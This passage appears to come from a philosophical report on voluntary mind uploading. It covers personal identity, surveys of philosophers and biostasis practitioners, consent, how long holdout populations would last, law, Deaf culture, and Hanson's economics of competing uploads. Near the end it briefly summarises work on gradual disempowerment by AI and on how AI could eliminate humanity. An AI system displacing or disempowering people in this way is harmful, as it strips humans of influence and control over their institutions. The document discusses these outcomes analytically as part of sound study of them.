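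Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded, most will stop doubting that uploads are conscious, and the belief that gradual uploading kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". Hayworth expects uploading to be as ordinary as laser eye surgery by 2110, with nobody seriously worried about whether they will survive it. Both may well be right about what people will believe, but the belief that people survive uploading would spread in the same way whether or not it was true.

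Hayworth argues that refusing to upload is bad philosophy. He tells of a man with a dangerous bulge in a brain artery. Surgeons could save him by cooling his brain and stopping all its activity for an hour, but he refuses because he believes nobody could survive that, and he dies. The operation is real, and patients recover from it. Hayworth expects our grandchildren to see us as we see that man. In his view, people reject uploading because they identify themselves with their momentary point of view, which is much like anyone else's. He thinks a lifetime of memories, skills and habits makes a person unique, and that an upload would keep those.

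But the same brain starts working again after the operation, whereas a destructive scan destroys the brain, and people disagree about whether the person can survive that loss. Someone who fully accepted Olson's arguments could have the operation without worrying about identity. Hayworth also concedes that science can't tell us what to regard as our true self, and that this is partly a matter of preference. If so, a woman who identifies herself with her living body, an option he doesn't consider, has not made a scientific mistake by refusing to upload.

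### What philosophers and practitioners believe

In 2020, the philosophy database PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers around the world. Its *Survey questions* includes the item "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the 1,017 philosophers who answered, 54% accepted or leaned toward death, 27% accepted or leaned toward survival, and 18% gave some other answer.

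The survey question doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual, which Chalmers thinks is important, or whether the emulation is conscious. A philosopher could have answered "death" for Olson's reason or for Searle's. Another question concerned a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, so the result has an ordinary living brain. Only 40% leaned toward death in that case, and 35% toward survival. Some of the extra pessimism about uploading may therefore come from doubts about conscious machines, though the two groups of respondents were not identical.

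In the same survey, 67% thought that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand, but only 27% rejected the idea that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 39% accepted it. Apparently, many philosophers who agree with Searle about the room don't rule out conscious machines.

The sample is also limited. About 23% of the 7,685 philosophers contacted completed the survey. The uploading question was one of 60 that were each assigned to only a sixth of participants. The rest could choose whether to answer it, so those with strong views about uploading may have been more likely to do so.

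McKenzie and colleagues found almost the opposite balance among biostasis practitioners, their term for people who work on long-term preservation. They invited 46 people, and 22 responded. They asked for opinions on whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done optimally. They asked respondents who would never want to be preserved to imagine how someone they knew who had signed up would answer.

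| Would it be revival and allow experience to continue? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 (59%) |
| Lean toward thinking that it would | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean toward thinking that it would not | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 (18%) |

So 73% at least leaned toward revival and 23% leaned against it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this field are likely to be more optimistic about it than other scientists. The question is also about a different situation from the free case, because a healthy volunteer could lose decades of life if the emulation turns out to be a stranger, while someone already declared dead has little to lose.

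Neither survey can show whether uploading is death. Practitioners know more than most people about whether a preserved brain keeps the information an emulation would need, but that doesn't tell them whether the emulation would be the same person. Philosophers know the arguments about identity, but their answers depend heavily on which theory they already accept. Chalmers reports that in an earlier PhilPapers survey, from 2009, those who favored a psychological theory of identity chose survival over death in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while those who favored a biological theory chose death by 70% to 12%.

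The surveys do support Agar's claim that well-informed people disagree. Nearly a quarter of practitioners doubted that emulation would bring anyone back, even though many of them have devoted years to the hope of revival. The 54% of philosophers who considered uploading a form of death would not justify a clinic in telling patients they had a 54% chance of dying, because a share of votes is not a probability. But the clinic could not credibly say that only a fringe believed the procedure would kill them.

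## Whose consent would be needed

A clinic can ask a woman whether she agrees to be uploaded. Asking whether she agrees to the end of biological humanity would be pointless, because her upload won't cause it and her refusal won't prevent it. If billions of people upload voluntarily, each will have agreed to their own upload without anyone having agreed to that outcome.

On one view, each person's own consent to uploading is enough, because people have authority over their own bodies and lives and nobody has a duty to the species to remain part of it. Mountain villages in Spain and Japan have emptied through similar individual choices. Households left one after another for schools, work or relatives in the city, and nobody ever decided collectively to close the village. The old people who stayed longest may have been lonely, but it is hard to name a family that wronged them by leaving.

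Many people seem to think this way about a related choice. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 249 Swiss adults about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. About 87% said it should be a matter of personal choice if it met high medical standards, though only 20% had signed up or were interested. The researchers' affiliations include a cryopreservation company. The only other answer offered was that the practice violated common decency, so respondents could not say that it was harmless for one person but worrying if everyone did it.

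The case for a joint decision starts from the old maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. Roman lawyers applied it to joint guardians of children, who could end the guardianship only if all of them agreed. Biological humanity might be a similar shared responsibility, which no one may end alone.

A better argument is that separate choices can produce a result that everybody dislikes. Suppose each of eight billion people would gain 10 units of well-being from uploading but lose 15 if biological humans disappeared. One person's staying would not save the species, so each does better by uploading. If everyone uploads, each person ends up at 10 − 15 = −5. If a million people stayed biological and kept the species going, they would be at 0 and everyone else at 10, so even the million would be better off than if everyone had uploaded. But each of the million would be tempted to upload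 for the extra 10, so keeping enough of them would take an agreement or a fund to pay volunteers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how well-informed people could all consent to their own uploads and all regret the outcome.

People considering their own upload may not think much about the species. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 people a website about two uploaded characters and asked them to rank their three greatest worries from a list. Mental abuse or torture scored 95 points. The impact on humanity as a species scored 32, slightly less than having no physical body.

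A person can also accept for herself the risk that uploading would kill her, but neither her consent nor anyone else's authorizes risking the whole future.

### What a veto would cost

If a joint decision has to be unanimous, one holdout can stop everybody. About 60 million people die every year. If uploading would have saved them, about 600 million people would die because a holdout refused for ten years. It is hard to see what could give him that authority over strangers, however sincerely he loves the species.

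Giving an objector a veto over uploading would not guarantee the survival of the species, because the people he barred from uploading could still stop having children. He can keep *Homo sapiens* in existence for his own lifetime by declining to upload. To guarantee that it survives after his death, he would need the power to make other people become parents, and he has no right to use their bodies that way.

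Majority voting prevents one person from blocking everyone else, but it has limits too. A majority could not properly order holdouts to upload, because that would still be forced uploading. It also could not easily justify keeping a dying man in his body for the sake of the species. A vote makes more sense for things no individual controls, such as paying volunteers to stay biological, storing embryos, or delaying uploads of the healthy until the evidence about consciousness improves. People may still need to settle these matters together even if individual consent can make each upload permissible.

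### How long holdouts would last

Suppose 99% of people have uploaded and 80 million holdouts remain. Let *f* be the average number of children per holdout woman, and *u* the share of those children who upload before having biological children. If half the children are girls and nearly all survive to adulthood, each generation is (*f*/2)(1 − *u*) times the size of the last.

If women have two children each and 40% of those children upload early, each generation would be 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 times the size of the one before. After 19 generations there would be about 4,900 biological humans, just under the forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000. The number would fall below one after 36 generations, or more than a thousand years at 30 years per generation.

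| Children per woman | Share who upload before having children | Size of each generation relative to the last | Generations until below 5,000 | Generations until below one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.45 | 13 | 23 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 | 19 | 36 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | Never | Never |
| 4 | 40% | 1.2 | Never | Never |

The holdouts in the last row increase, and would number eight billion again after about 25 generations. Their population does not shrink as long as *u* is no more than 1 − 2/*f*. A community with six children per woman could lose two thirds of every generation to uploading and stay the same size.

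The Amish, who refuse many modern technologies, show that this can happen. Their North American population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, although young people are free to leave. With six children per woman and 15% leaving, the formula gives a growth factor of 2.55. The actual factor has been about 2.4 every 25 years.

The table also holds both rates fixed, but they would probably change. After several generations of voluntary uploading, the remaining families would be the ones with the strongest reasons to stay, and they would probably pass some of those reasons on to their children. The share uploading would then fall. It might rise instead if the communities became too small to maintain schools or offer young people much choice of whom to marry.

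So free choice alone may never lead everyone to upload. For 80 million holdouts with two children per woman to vanish within two generations, about 99.99% of each generation would have to upload before having children. People can agree that widely without being pressured, since hardly anyone who can have an anesthetic chooses surgery without one. But they disagree about bodies, death and God far more than they do about pain. If biological humans disappeared quickly, that would be a good reason to check whether people had been pressured, even if every consent form was in order.

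### What surveys suggest about uptake

No survey has measured *u*. The closest figure comes from Thornton and colleagues, who found that 38% of their participants would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter would have done so and almost twice as many would not. Thornton's participants had just spent an average of over an hour on a website about uploads, and there was no control group, so the site's stories may have raised the figure. Dying people have also usually had any children they will have. Even if 38% is accurate, we can't infer much from it about how many healthy 25-year-olds would upload.

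People's survey answers may also be a poor guide to what they do. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20% of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up and 6% had decided to be preserved. Six percent of American adults would be about 15 million people, but according to Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues, only about 3,100 people in the United States have made arrangements. The gap might be smaller for uploading, because cryopreservation is expensive and nobody has been revived from it, while in the scenario uploading is cheap and the uploads telephone their families.

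Other surveys find the public divided and generally unenthusiastic. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, asked 1,015 Americans in 2024 whether they supported developing the technology. The average answer was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, a little below neutral. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports a survey of 5,153 British adults in which 19% said they would like to live forever if scientists could make it possible and 60% said they would not. Men were about twice as likely as women to want it (25% against 12%). If the same difference held for uploading, the holdouts would be mostly women, who could have children using stored sperm, so their numbers would fall more slowly than the overall rate of uploading suggested.

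Most of the psychological research is about whether people think uploading is moral, rather than whether they want to do it. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, reports four studies in which 952 participants were told a story about a scientist who uploads himself gradually. His body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. People who cared more about moral purity, or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned him more, while science fiction fans approved. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, reports a later survey of 1,007 people that used a similar story. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that death is the end, 4.21 among the unsure, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife.

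The differences are modest, but they suggest who the long-term holdouts might be. Religious people tend to have larger families, so the communities least drawn to uploading may also have the most children. These communities would then combine a high *f* with a low *u*, which is how holdouts increase. Not all holdouts would be religious. One of Thornton's participants, who wrote that "there is a charm in becoming compost," was content with the ordinary cycle of life.

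These attitudes could change. Waite and Spencer point out that people deeply mistrusted vaccination at first. They also found that younger people were keener on living forever, but can't tell whether that generation will lose interest as it ages.

### Children

Parents may consent to an operation on a child too young to understand it because the child needs it and can't wait. A healthy five-year-old can wait to be uploaded. If she stays biological until she is grown, she can still choose either life, but a destructive scan at five would make the choice for her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's claim to have such choices kept open until adulthood the right to an open future, and it seems decisive against uploading a child unless the child is dying.

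There are also practical reasons to wait. A five-year-old's brain is still developing, so technicians would have to simulate years of future growth, including puberty, and somebody would have to decide how that growth should go. A non-destructive scan would allow the child's biological life to continue, but it would create a second child who had not consented either and would also need bringing up.

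Waiting could be hard on a child whose parents had already uploaded, since they could still talk and read to the child but couldn't give physical care. That is a reason for the parents to postpone their own uploads rather than hurry the child's. Teenagers are a harder case. English courts have accepted since 1985 that someone under sixteen can consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough, and some fifteen-year-olds would understand uploading as well as their parents did.

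If a rule prohibited uploading healthy children, voluntary uploading could not end biological humanity until the youngest child had grown up, at least fifteen or twenty years after the last birth.

### People who are never born

If everyone uploads, some people who would have been born with organic brains never will be. Their consent can't be a requirement, because no one has ever agreed to be born, but it is disputed whether they could have a complaint. Finneron-Burns assumes that they can't. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute this in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), and they think that even Scanlon's contractualism allows that coming into existence can be good for someone.

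One reason they give elsewhere is that most of us think creating a child can be bad for the child if its life will be miserable. It would be odd to accept that but deny that a wonderful life can be good for the person who gets it. But something can be good for those who receive it without wronging those who don't, especially if they never exist. And if there is a duty to create happy lives, uploads could fulfill it by making new minds.

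Those new minds would exist, so they could complain. One might complain that nobody asked her whether she wanted to be born with a body, but she could not have been born with one, since a biological child would have been somebody else. She would have a much stronger complaint if her makers had given her a wretched life, or had destroyed every stored embryo so that no one could ever have a biological child again.

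### Earlier generations

The dead might also have a stake in whether humanity continues. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend an argument they first published in 2020. They imagine that Michael donates part of his liver to Jeff, a very ill stranger, although he has no duty to do so and loses ten years of life. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. They think Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. More generally, if someone makes a great sacrifice that nobody could have demanded, reasonably judging that it will let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong that person if they fail to promote that good. Many people in the past made such sacrifices for the future, so letting humanity die out could wrong them.

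Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what realizing the benefits of a sacrifice means, and that the argument assumes without support that existence benefits people. She compares past generations to someone who gives the neighbors a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children. If the neighbors spend it on a new kitchen, she says, they betray no trust, because they never agreed to anything.

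Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbors do betray the giver's trust but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They answer her other objection by saying that the people with a complaint are those in the past, whose sacrifices achieve less if there are no future lives to benefit. They also accept that people cannot oblige others to sacrifice more than they did themselves, and that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there is no sharp line at which we have done enough.

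Kaczmarek and Beard's account is more favorable to voluntary uploading than it may seem. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and disobeyed his orders. If he wanted people to go on living, uploads who live for centuries make the risk he took more worthwhile. Some of the dead would surely have hated the idea of uploading, but Kaczmarek and Beard say that the living must respond to the moral reasons a sacrifice creates, which need not match the wishes of the person who made it. The limit on sacrifice also matters, because Michael gave up ten years, whereas a holdout who stays biological for her ancestors' sake might give up centuries.

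On this account, the dead have a much stronger complaint about the childless case, where nobody is left to benefit. They would have the same complaint about the free case if the uploads were not conscious.

### Agreeing to something nobody can try first

Even a competent adult may struggle to give informed consent to uploading, because both survival and the underlying science are in dispute. Neuroscientists are split on whether memories in a preserved brain could ever be uploaded, according to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*. McKenzie and colleagues asked biostasis practitioners what measurement would convince them that a preserved brain still held a person's memories and identity. Being able to trace the brain's wiring would convince 81%, while 19% said no indirect measurement would be enough. Working uploads would settle some of these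 disagreements.

Better science would not remove another difficulty, which the philosopher L. A. Paul describes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that they love it and that you can't understand it until you try. You can't imagine what it would be like, so you can't compare it with your present life. You also can't simply trust your friends, because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy. Paul thinks having a first child is like this. It teaches parents something they could not have learned any other way, and it changes what they care about.

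Uploading looks like a close match, including the enthusiastic friends, but how close depends on what an upload's life is like. If a woman wakes in a simulation of her own kitchen, with the same tastes and worries about her sister, the first week may change her less than having a baby would. If she can run a thousand times faster or merge her memories with other people's, she can't picture what she is choosing. Paul suggests making such decisions by asking whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become, which you can answer honestly without knowing how it will turn out.

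Paul's argument doesn't make consent to uploading invalid, any more than it makes parenthood involuntary. But it does mean that a clinic can't fully inform a patient by playing her recordings of happy uploads. The clinic should tell her that she can't know beforehand what being uploaded will be like, and give her time to change her mind before the procedure.

Consent matters more because a destructive scan leaves no brain to go back to. A person who uploads also has to trust whoever runs the computer. Participants in the study by Thornton and colleagues worried about hacking, about who would own their minds, and about serving a "life sentence" with no option to die. Consent to one upload does not cover being copied, sold or kept running forever, so an upload would need ways to refuse those things later, including a way to stop running.

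### What the law lets people agree to

In most legal systems, consent is no defense to killing. In 2001 a German man killed and ate another man who had answered his advertisement and wanted to die. A court convicted him of manslaughter and, after a retrial in 2006, of murder. Surgeons may cut people open with their consent because surgery is supposed to leave the patient alive. The legality of a destructive scan could therefore depend on whether it is more like surgery or killing, and philosophers disagree about that.

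Some places make an exception for assisted dying, though usually a narrow one. Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to adults who are expected to die within six months. The Netherlands lets doctors end the life of a patient who is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Neither law would cover a healthy thirty-year-old who wanted to upload. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2020, when it held that people have a right to end their own lives with help from anyone willing to give it, whether or not they are ill. But they must perform the final act themselves, so a German clinic might have to let the patient start the scanner.

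Biostasis practitioners already work around such rules. McKenzie and colleagues note that in this field, "ideal conditions" means starting just after a doctor declares the patient legally dead. Starting earlier would preserve the brain better, and people sometimes do this for pets, but McKenzie and colleagues know of no country that allows it for humans.

Uploading under the same rule would barely reduce the number of biological humans, so the free case requires legislatures to let healthy adults upload. Legislators would then be voting on whether to permit uploading, not on whether biological humans should disappear. They could easily support the first without wanting the second, just as legislators who make divorce easier are not voting to end marriage.

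Legislators might find the public fairly untroubled by the comparison with suicide. In the research by Laakasuo and colleagues, people's judgments didn't depend on whether the scientist's body died, and people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, apparently because they saw it as a way of avoiding death. That may help explain how a law could pass, but it doesn't show that uploading does avoid death.

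### Cochlear implants and Deaf culture

Cochlear implants, electronic devices that stimulate the hearing nerve, have already prompted a debate about a technology that many individuals want but that might end a community. Many people who use sign language call themselves Deaf, with a capital letter, and regard themselves as a linguistic minority with its own history, humor and theater. *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, takes seriously the objection that giving implants to deaf children on a large scale could destroy this culture. As with uploading, families decide about one person at a time, without anyone deciding whether the culture should continue.

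Few people think Deaf adults should be able to veto another family's operation, which supports the conclusion that holdouts have no veto over uploads. Deaf adults can still reasonably ask that parents hear from Deaf people before deciding, and that schools keep teaching sign language. Holdouts could similarly ask for honest clinics and for hospitals that still treat organic bodies.

Parents have a stronger reason to decide for a child about cochlear implants than about uploading. An implant helps a child born deaf to learn speech mainly if surgeons fit it in the first few years, so parents who wait for the child's own consent have in effect decided against it. Nothing in the scenario suggests that uploading works better at two than at twenty, so a child would lose little by waiting. The argument for waiting would be weaker if early uploading turned out to have large benefits.

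The parallel fails in two other ways. A child with an implant keeps her own brain, can take off the external part of the device, and can learn to sign as well as speak, whereas a destructive upload can't return to her old brain. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most of the people deciding on implants are outside the culture the decision affects, but biological humans in the free case decide for themselves. The two cases would be more alike if uploads were raising the last biological children and choosing for them.

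Deaf history also gives a reason to be suspicious when a way of life declines. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan, nearly all of them hearing, voted that schools should teach deaf children through speech instead of sign. Many schools stopped using sign language, and some punished children for signing. This happened long before anyone had an implant. A count of signing classrooms would have shown the decline, but not that the pupils had no choice.

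## Whether a choice made under economic competition is free

Even if nobody closes schools or punishes people for refusing to upload, employers could leave them without a good alternative just by hiring whoever costs least. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) explained how this might happen in *If Uploads Come First*.

### The contract lawyer

His example is a contract lawyer who has already uploaded. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job and her husband, and the copy will start from scratch, though it won't need a childhood or law school. If she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, she may well agree. If pay is high, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its salary.

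An uploaded lawyer has a reason to keep copying herself as long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept for a copy. Each copy competes with every other lawyer, so pay falls. It would fall even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, because a few willing uploads could fill the whole profession. Hanson expects pay to drop almost to the lowest wage that any one of those uploads would accept.

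Biological lawyers could not live on that. Suppose a biological lawyer needs $30,000 a year and an upload needs $300 for computing and electricity. Uploads would be copied until pay fell to near $300, and the biological lawyer would have had to leave the profession long before then. Other jobs would follow at different speeds. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads might have clumsy robot hands.

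He assumed that uploads would arrive before anyone could program a computer to do most human work. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he estimated that such programs were two to four centuries away. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so it will probably push wages down first. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a chance of about one in three that AI will make human wages too low to live on within 20 years, and two in three within 100. In that case people would lose their jobs to AI rather than to uploads, but those without jobs might still be under pressure to upload.

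The pressure to upload would come mainly from the cost of living. Uploading would not get most people their jobs back because, as Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most uploads would be copies of the best few hundred humans. A displaced lawyer who uploaded would be competing with a million copies of a better lawyer. But on the invented figures, savings that would support her for one year in her body would last her a hundred years as an upload.

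### Who could live without a wage

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, biological people live far from the crowded upload cities, mostly in comfortable retirement. They start out owning all the land, companies and patents, and cheap labor makes the world as a whole much richer.

Whether a particular person gains depends on what she owns. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year from work and $5,000 from shares. If uploads take her job, she is no worse off once her shares pay eleven times as much. In the book, Hanson guesses that an upload economy would double every month, so if her shares kept pace, this would take less than four months. At an ordinary growth rate of 3% a year, it would take 81 years. A neighbor who owns no shares would gain nothing from their growth.

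In 1994 Hanson advised people to prepare by spreading their savings, and even by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. Biological people would also need a way to profit from the uploads' work, such as owning the firms that lend uploads money for their computers, but the law would have to let those firms collect. He expected that many people would not prepare and would later ask politicians to rescue them. He thought politicians should then tax uploads and copies and give the money to the losers rather than ban uploads.

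So Hanson claims that uploading *could* make almost everyone better off, because the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers. They might not do so, and he admits that politicians have often failed to find such deals. One difficulty, raised in a footnote, is that the tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, since each upload would be living on very little.

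People who own nothing would need charity if governments did not help. Hanson told io9 that other humans might or might not provide it, and that charity from uploads might "focus on offering humans a chance to become ems". The offer could be entirely kind, since a donor with a fixed budget could support a hundred people as uploads for the price of supporting one in a body. But a hungry person would still have to choose between uploading and starving, which is a very clear example of a choice made under pressure.

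### Whether the uploads would let them keep it

In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's description of biological people as marginalized. He argued that if they own most of the world's wealth, they are in the position of shareholders, and workers don't dominate shareholders. But he doubted that they would keep their wealth for long.

Hanson compares biological people to retirees. Young workers could rob the old but don't, partly because doing so would undermine the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because some of the old are their parents. Caplan replies that uploads would run so fast that many generations would pass in a year. He calculates that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing biological people's property, the chance would be around 40% per calendar year.

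Caplan's figure requires about a hundred upload generations a year. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than brains and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be 40 a year, and the chance would be 18% in the first year and about 87% within ten. Both calculations assume that every generation faces the same risk, but property rights may grow safer as more people come to depend on them. Caplan doesn't fully believe his own forecast, because he expects employers to copy the most docile workers, who would pose no serious threat.

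Scientific American's reviewer was also more pessimistic than Hanson, and thought that very intelligent uploads should be able to find a way to take all of biological people's income. Without welfare, the reviewer thought, biological people would then die out. The review doesn't describe how uploads would take the income, but they would not have to steal anything. Biological families have to spend part of their income on food and housing, while uploads can reinvest nearly everything, so the families' share of the world's wealth could shrink every year. A small share of a huge economy might still be plenty, unless the price of farmland rose as quickly as the economy did. Hanson told readers who didn't want many copies of themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

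### What competition would do to the uploads

The uploads who win this competition might not enjoy winning. Hanson expects competition to favor those who value life even when it is hard, don't mind if a copy goes broke and loses its computer, and give up any pleasure that doesn't make them more productive. Lenders would speed this up by financing the people whose values were most extreme or easiest to change. Raising children would be a poor investment, because copying a trained adult would be much cheaper.

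In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom worried that love, humor, art and parenting might stop being economically worthwhile, leaving nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". He also imagined people buying software to do their thinking for them. Someone might buy a program for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one to run her personal life. Each purchase would make sense, but eventually there might be no conscious experience left.

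Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, thinks that technology will free minds from the conditions that made human traits useful, and that anyone who keeps those traits will lose out to someone who gives them up. Sotala compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands that copied faster took over. After 74 generations, it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

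One reader commented that human development has so far gone the other way. Hanson's essay suggests why that might not continue. In recent centuries, wealth has grown faster than the population could, so people have had more and more to spare for things that don't help them compete. But factories could make new uploads as fast as anyone could pay for them, so the surplus would disappear.

Hanson argues that if uploads make many poor copies of themselves, they evidently prefer that to making one rich copy, just as parents prefer children to a life of leisure. But competition would favor people who agreed to be copied on those terms. If one lawyer in a million is willing to live on $300 a year and makes a million copies, half of all lawyers will soon be content with $300, even though no one has changed their mind. A later survey might find the uploads perfectly satisfied, but it would be weak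 evidence of what the people who first uploaded had wanted.

Economic competition affects what people consent to. Without it, the uploads are faithful copies, and a woman might join them because her friends are there and still tell the same jokes. She would not have that reason a century later if competition had led the uploads to stop joking because it wastes time.

### A tipping point

Competition can leave everyone worse off even if nobody minds losing the species. In an example with invented numbers, let *x* be the share of people who have uploaded. Staying biological is worth 10 − 8*x*, because shops, hospitals and employers turn to uploads as their numbers grow. Uploading is worth 8 − 2*x*, because uploads also get in each other's way. The two are equal at *x* = 1/3.

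| Share who have uploaded | Value of staying biological | Value of uploading | Value of staying, with a guaranteed 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| All | 2 | 6 | 7 |

While fewer than a third of the population have uploaded, only people with a special reason, such as a terminal illness, are better off uploading than staying. If such people come to make up more than a third, everyone else is better off uploading too, and each person who does makes staying worse for the rest. Everyone's payoff falls from 10 to 6. No one would have gained by being the only person to stay, since the last holdout gets only 2.

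The average falls to its lowest point, about 5.8, when five sixths of people have uploaded. It then rises slightly, because each further upload takes someone out of a biological life worth no more than 3.3. If a government noticed the problem only then, banning uploads would do harm.

Now suppose a fund guarantees biological people a life worth at least 7. The value of uploading also falls to 7 when half the population has uploaded, so nobody else gains by uploading and the process stops there. If the uploads must fund the guarantee in equal shares, and what they give up is worth the same to the recipients, each pays (1 − *x*)(8*x* − 3)/*x*, and uploading stops sooner, at about 39%. A guarantee that began after 90% had uploaded would still protect the remaining tenth, but it would come too late for everyone else.

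The tipping point exists only because biological life gets worse faster than upload life does. If Hanson is right about investments, biological life might get better as more people upload, and most people could stay biological. The example describes what happens if he is wrong, or what happens to people with no investments.

### An outcome nobody intends

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about AI. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any machine seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Governments, for instance, need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. As machines take over these roles, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens. Redistribution would help people while it lasted,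 but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The argument also applies to uploads, because they too would replace biological workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Holdouts could lose services even if no official disliked them. A health ministry with a tight budget might close its least-used hospital every year, and after thirty years a woman with appendicitis might live eight hours from a surgeon.

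In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this leave out politics. In them, feedback only makes things worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people notice what is happening, argue about it and organize. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

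The tipping example has the same defect, since nobody in it votes or protests. Forecasts of mass uploading could provoke a movement to keep people biological, but it would have to form in time. When a third of the population has uploaded, biological life in the example is still worth 7.3, so it may be hard to rally people against a modest decline. Many of the people best placed to lead a protest might also have uploaded by then.

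*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that people may be able to deal with such problems as they emerge. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad if the AI shared our aims, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. The second point is in one way stronger for uploads, because power would pass to people's own relatives and friends. Even if uploads count as human, so that humanity as a whole kept its power, the holdouts would have lost theirs, just as the residents of a small town lose power when the county moves every decision to the city, even though the officials there are human.

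*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts weak influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, holdouts who can still vote for a new hospital are not permanently disempowered, even if their lives are getting harder, but they might be once uploads outnumber them a thousand to one.

### Nozick, Cohen and Olsaretti

If biological life becomes miserable, some people will upload just to escape it. Philosophers disagree about whether people act voluntarily when they have no good alternative.

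Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a person with few options chooses voluntarily depends on why the options are limited. He held that the choice is voluntary as long as the limits come from nature or from other people acting within their rights. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and agree on which partners are most desirable. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until only one man and one woman are left. Each would have preferred any of the others, but Nozick says they marry voluntarily even if they do so because the alternative is staying single. He thinks the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve, provided that everyone else was entitled to act as they did.

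On Nozick's account, uploading under economic pressure is usually voluntary, because the early uploaders had a right to upload and an employer has a right to hire someone cheaper. That changes if anyone acted wrongly, for example by cheating holdouts out of their savings. Nozick also limited what people may take for themselves, so nobody may claim all the water in a desert and charge whatever they like for it. Uploads might break this limit if they bought up nearly all the farmland, or if their computers heated the planet until crops failed. If they did, holdouts who uploaded to eat would not be choosing voluntarily.

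G. A. Cohen thought Nozick had confused being forced with being wronged. If a court rightly jails a murderer, Nozick's account implies that the murderer is not forced to stay in prison, which is absurd. For Cohen, circumstances force people to do something when they have no reasonable alternative, whoever is to blame. A worker who can survive only by selling his labor is forced to sell it, even if every employer is honest. On this account, a holdout who uploads because she can no longer feed herself is forced to upload.

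Cohen also argued that people can be unfree as a group even when each of them seems free. In his example, ten people are locked in a room with one key, which will let out only one of them. Any of them may pick it up and leave, but they can't all leave. He thought workers were in this position, because any one of them might escape by opening a shop but most could not. The same could be true of holdouts. Suppose a nature reserve has good homes for a million biological people, anyone may apply, and there are always vacancies. No particular person would have to upload, but if a billion people applied at once, nearly all of them would have to.

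In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. She imagines a woman who is free to leave her city but does not stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying in the surrounding desert. Another woman is not free to leave because an electric fence surrounds her city, but she stays voluntarily because she loves it there and has no wish to go.

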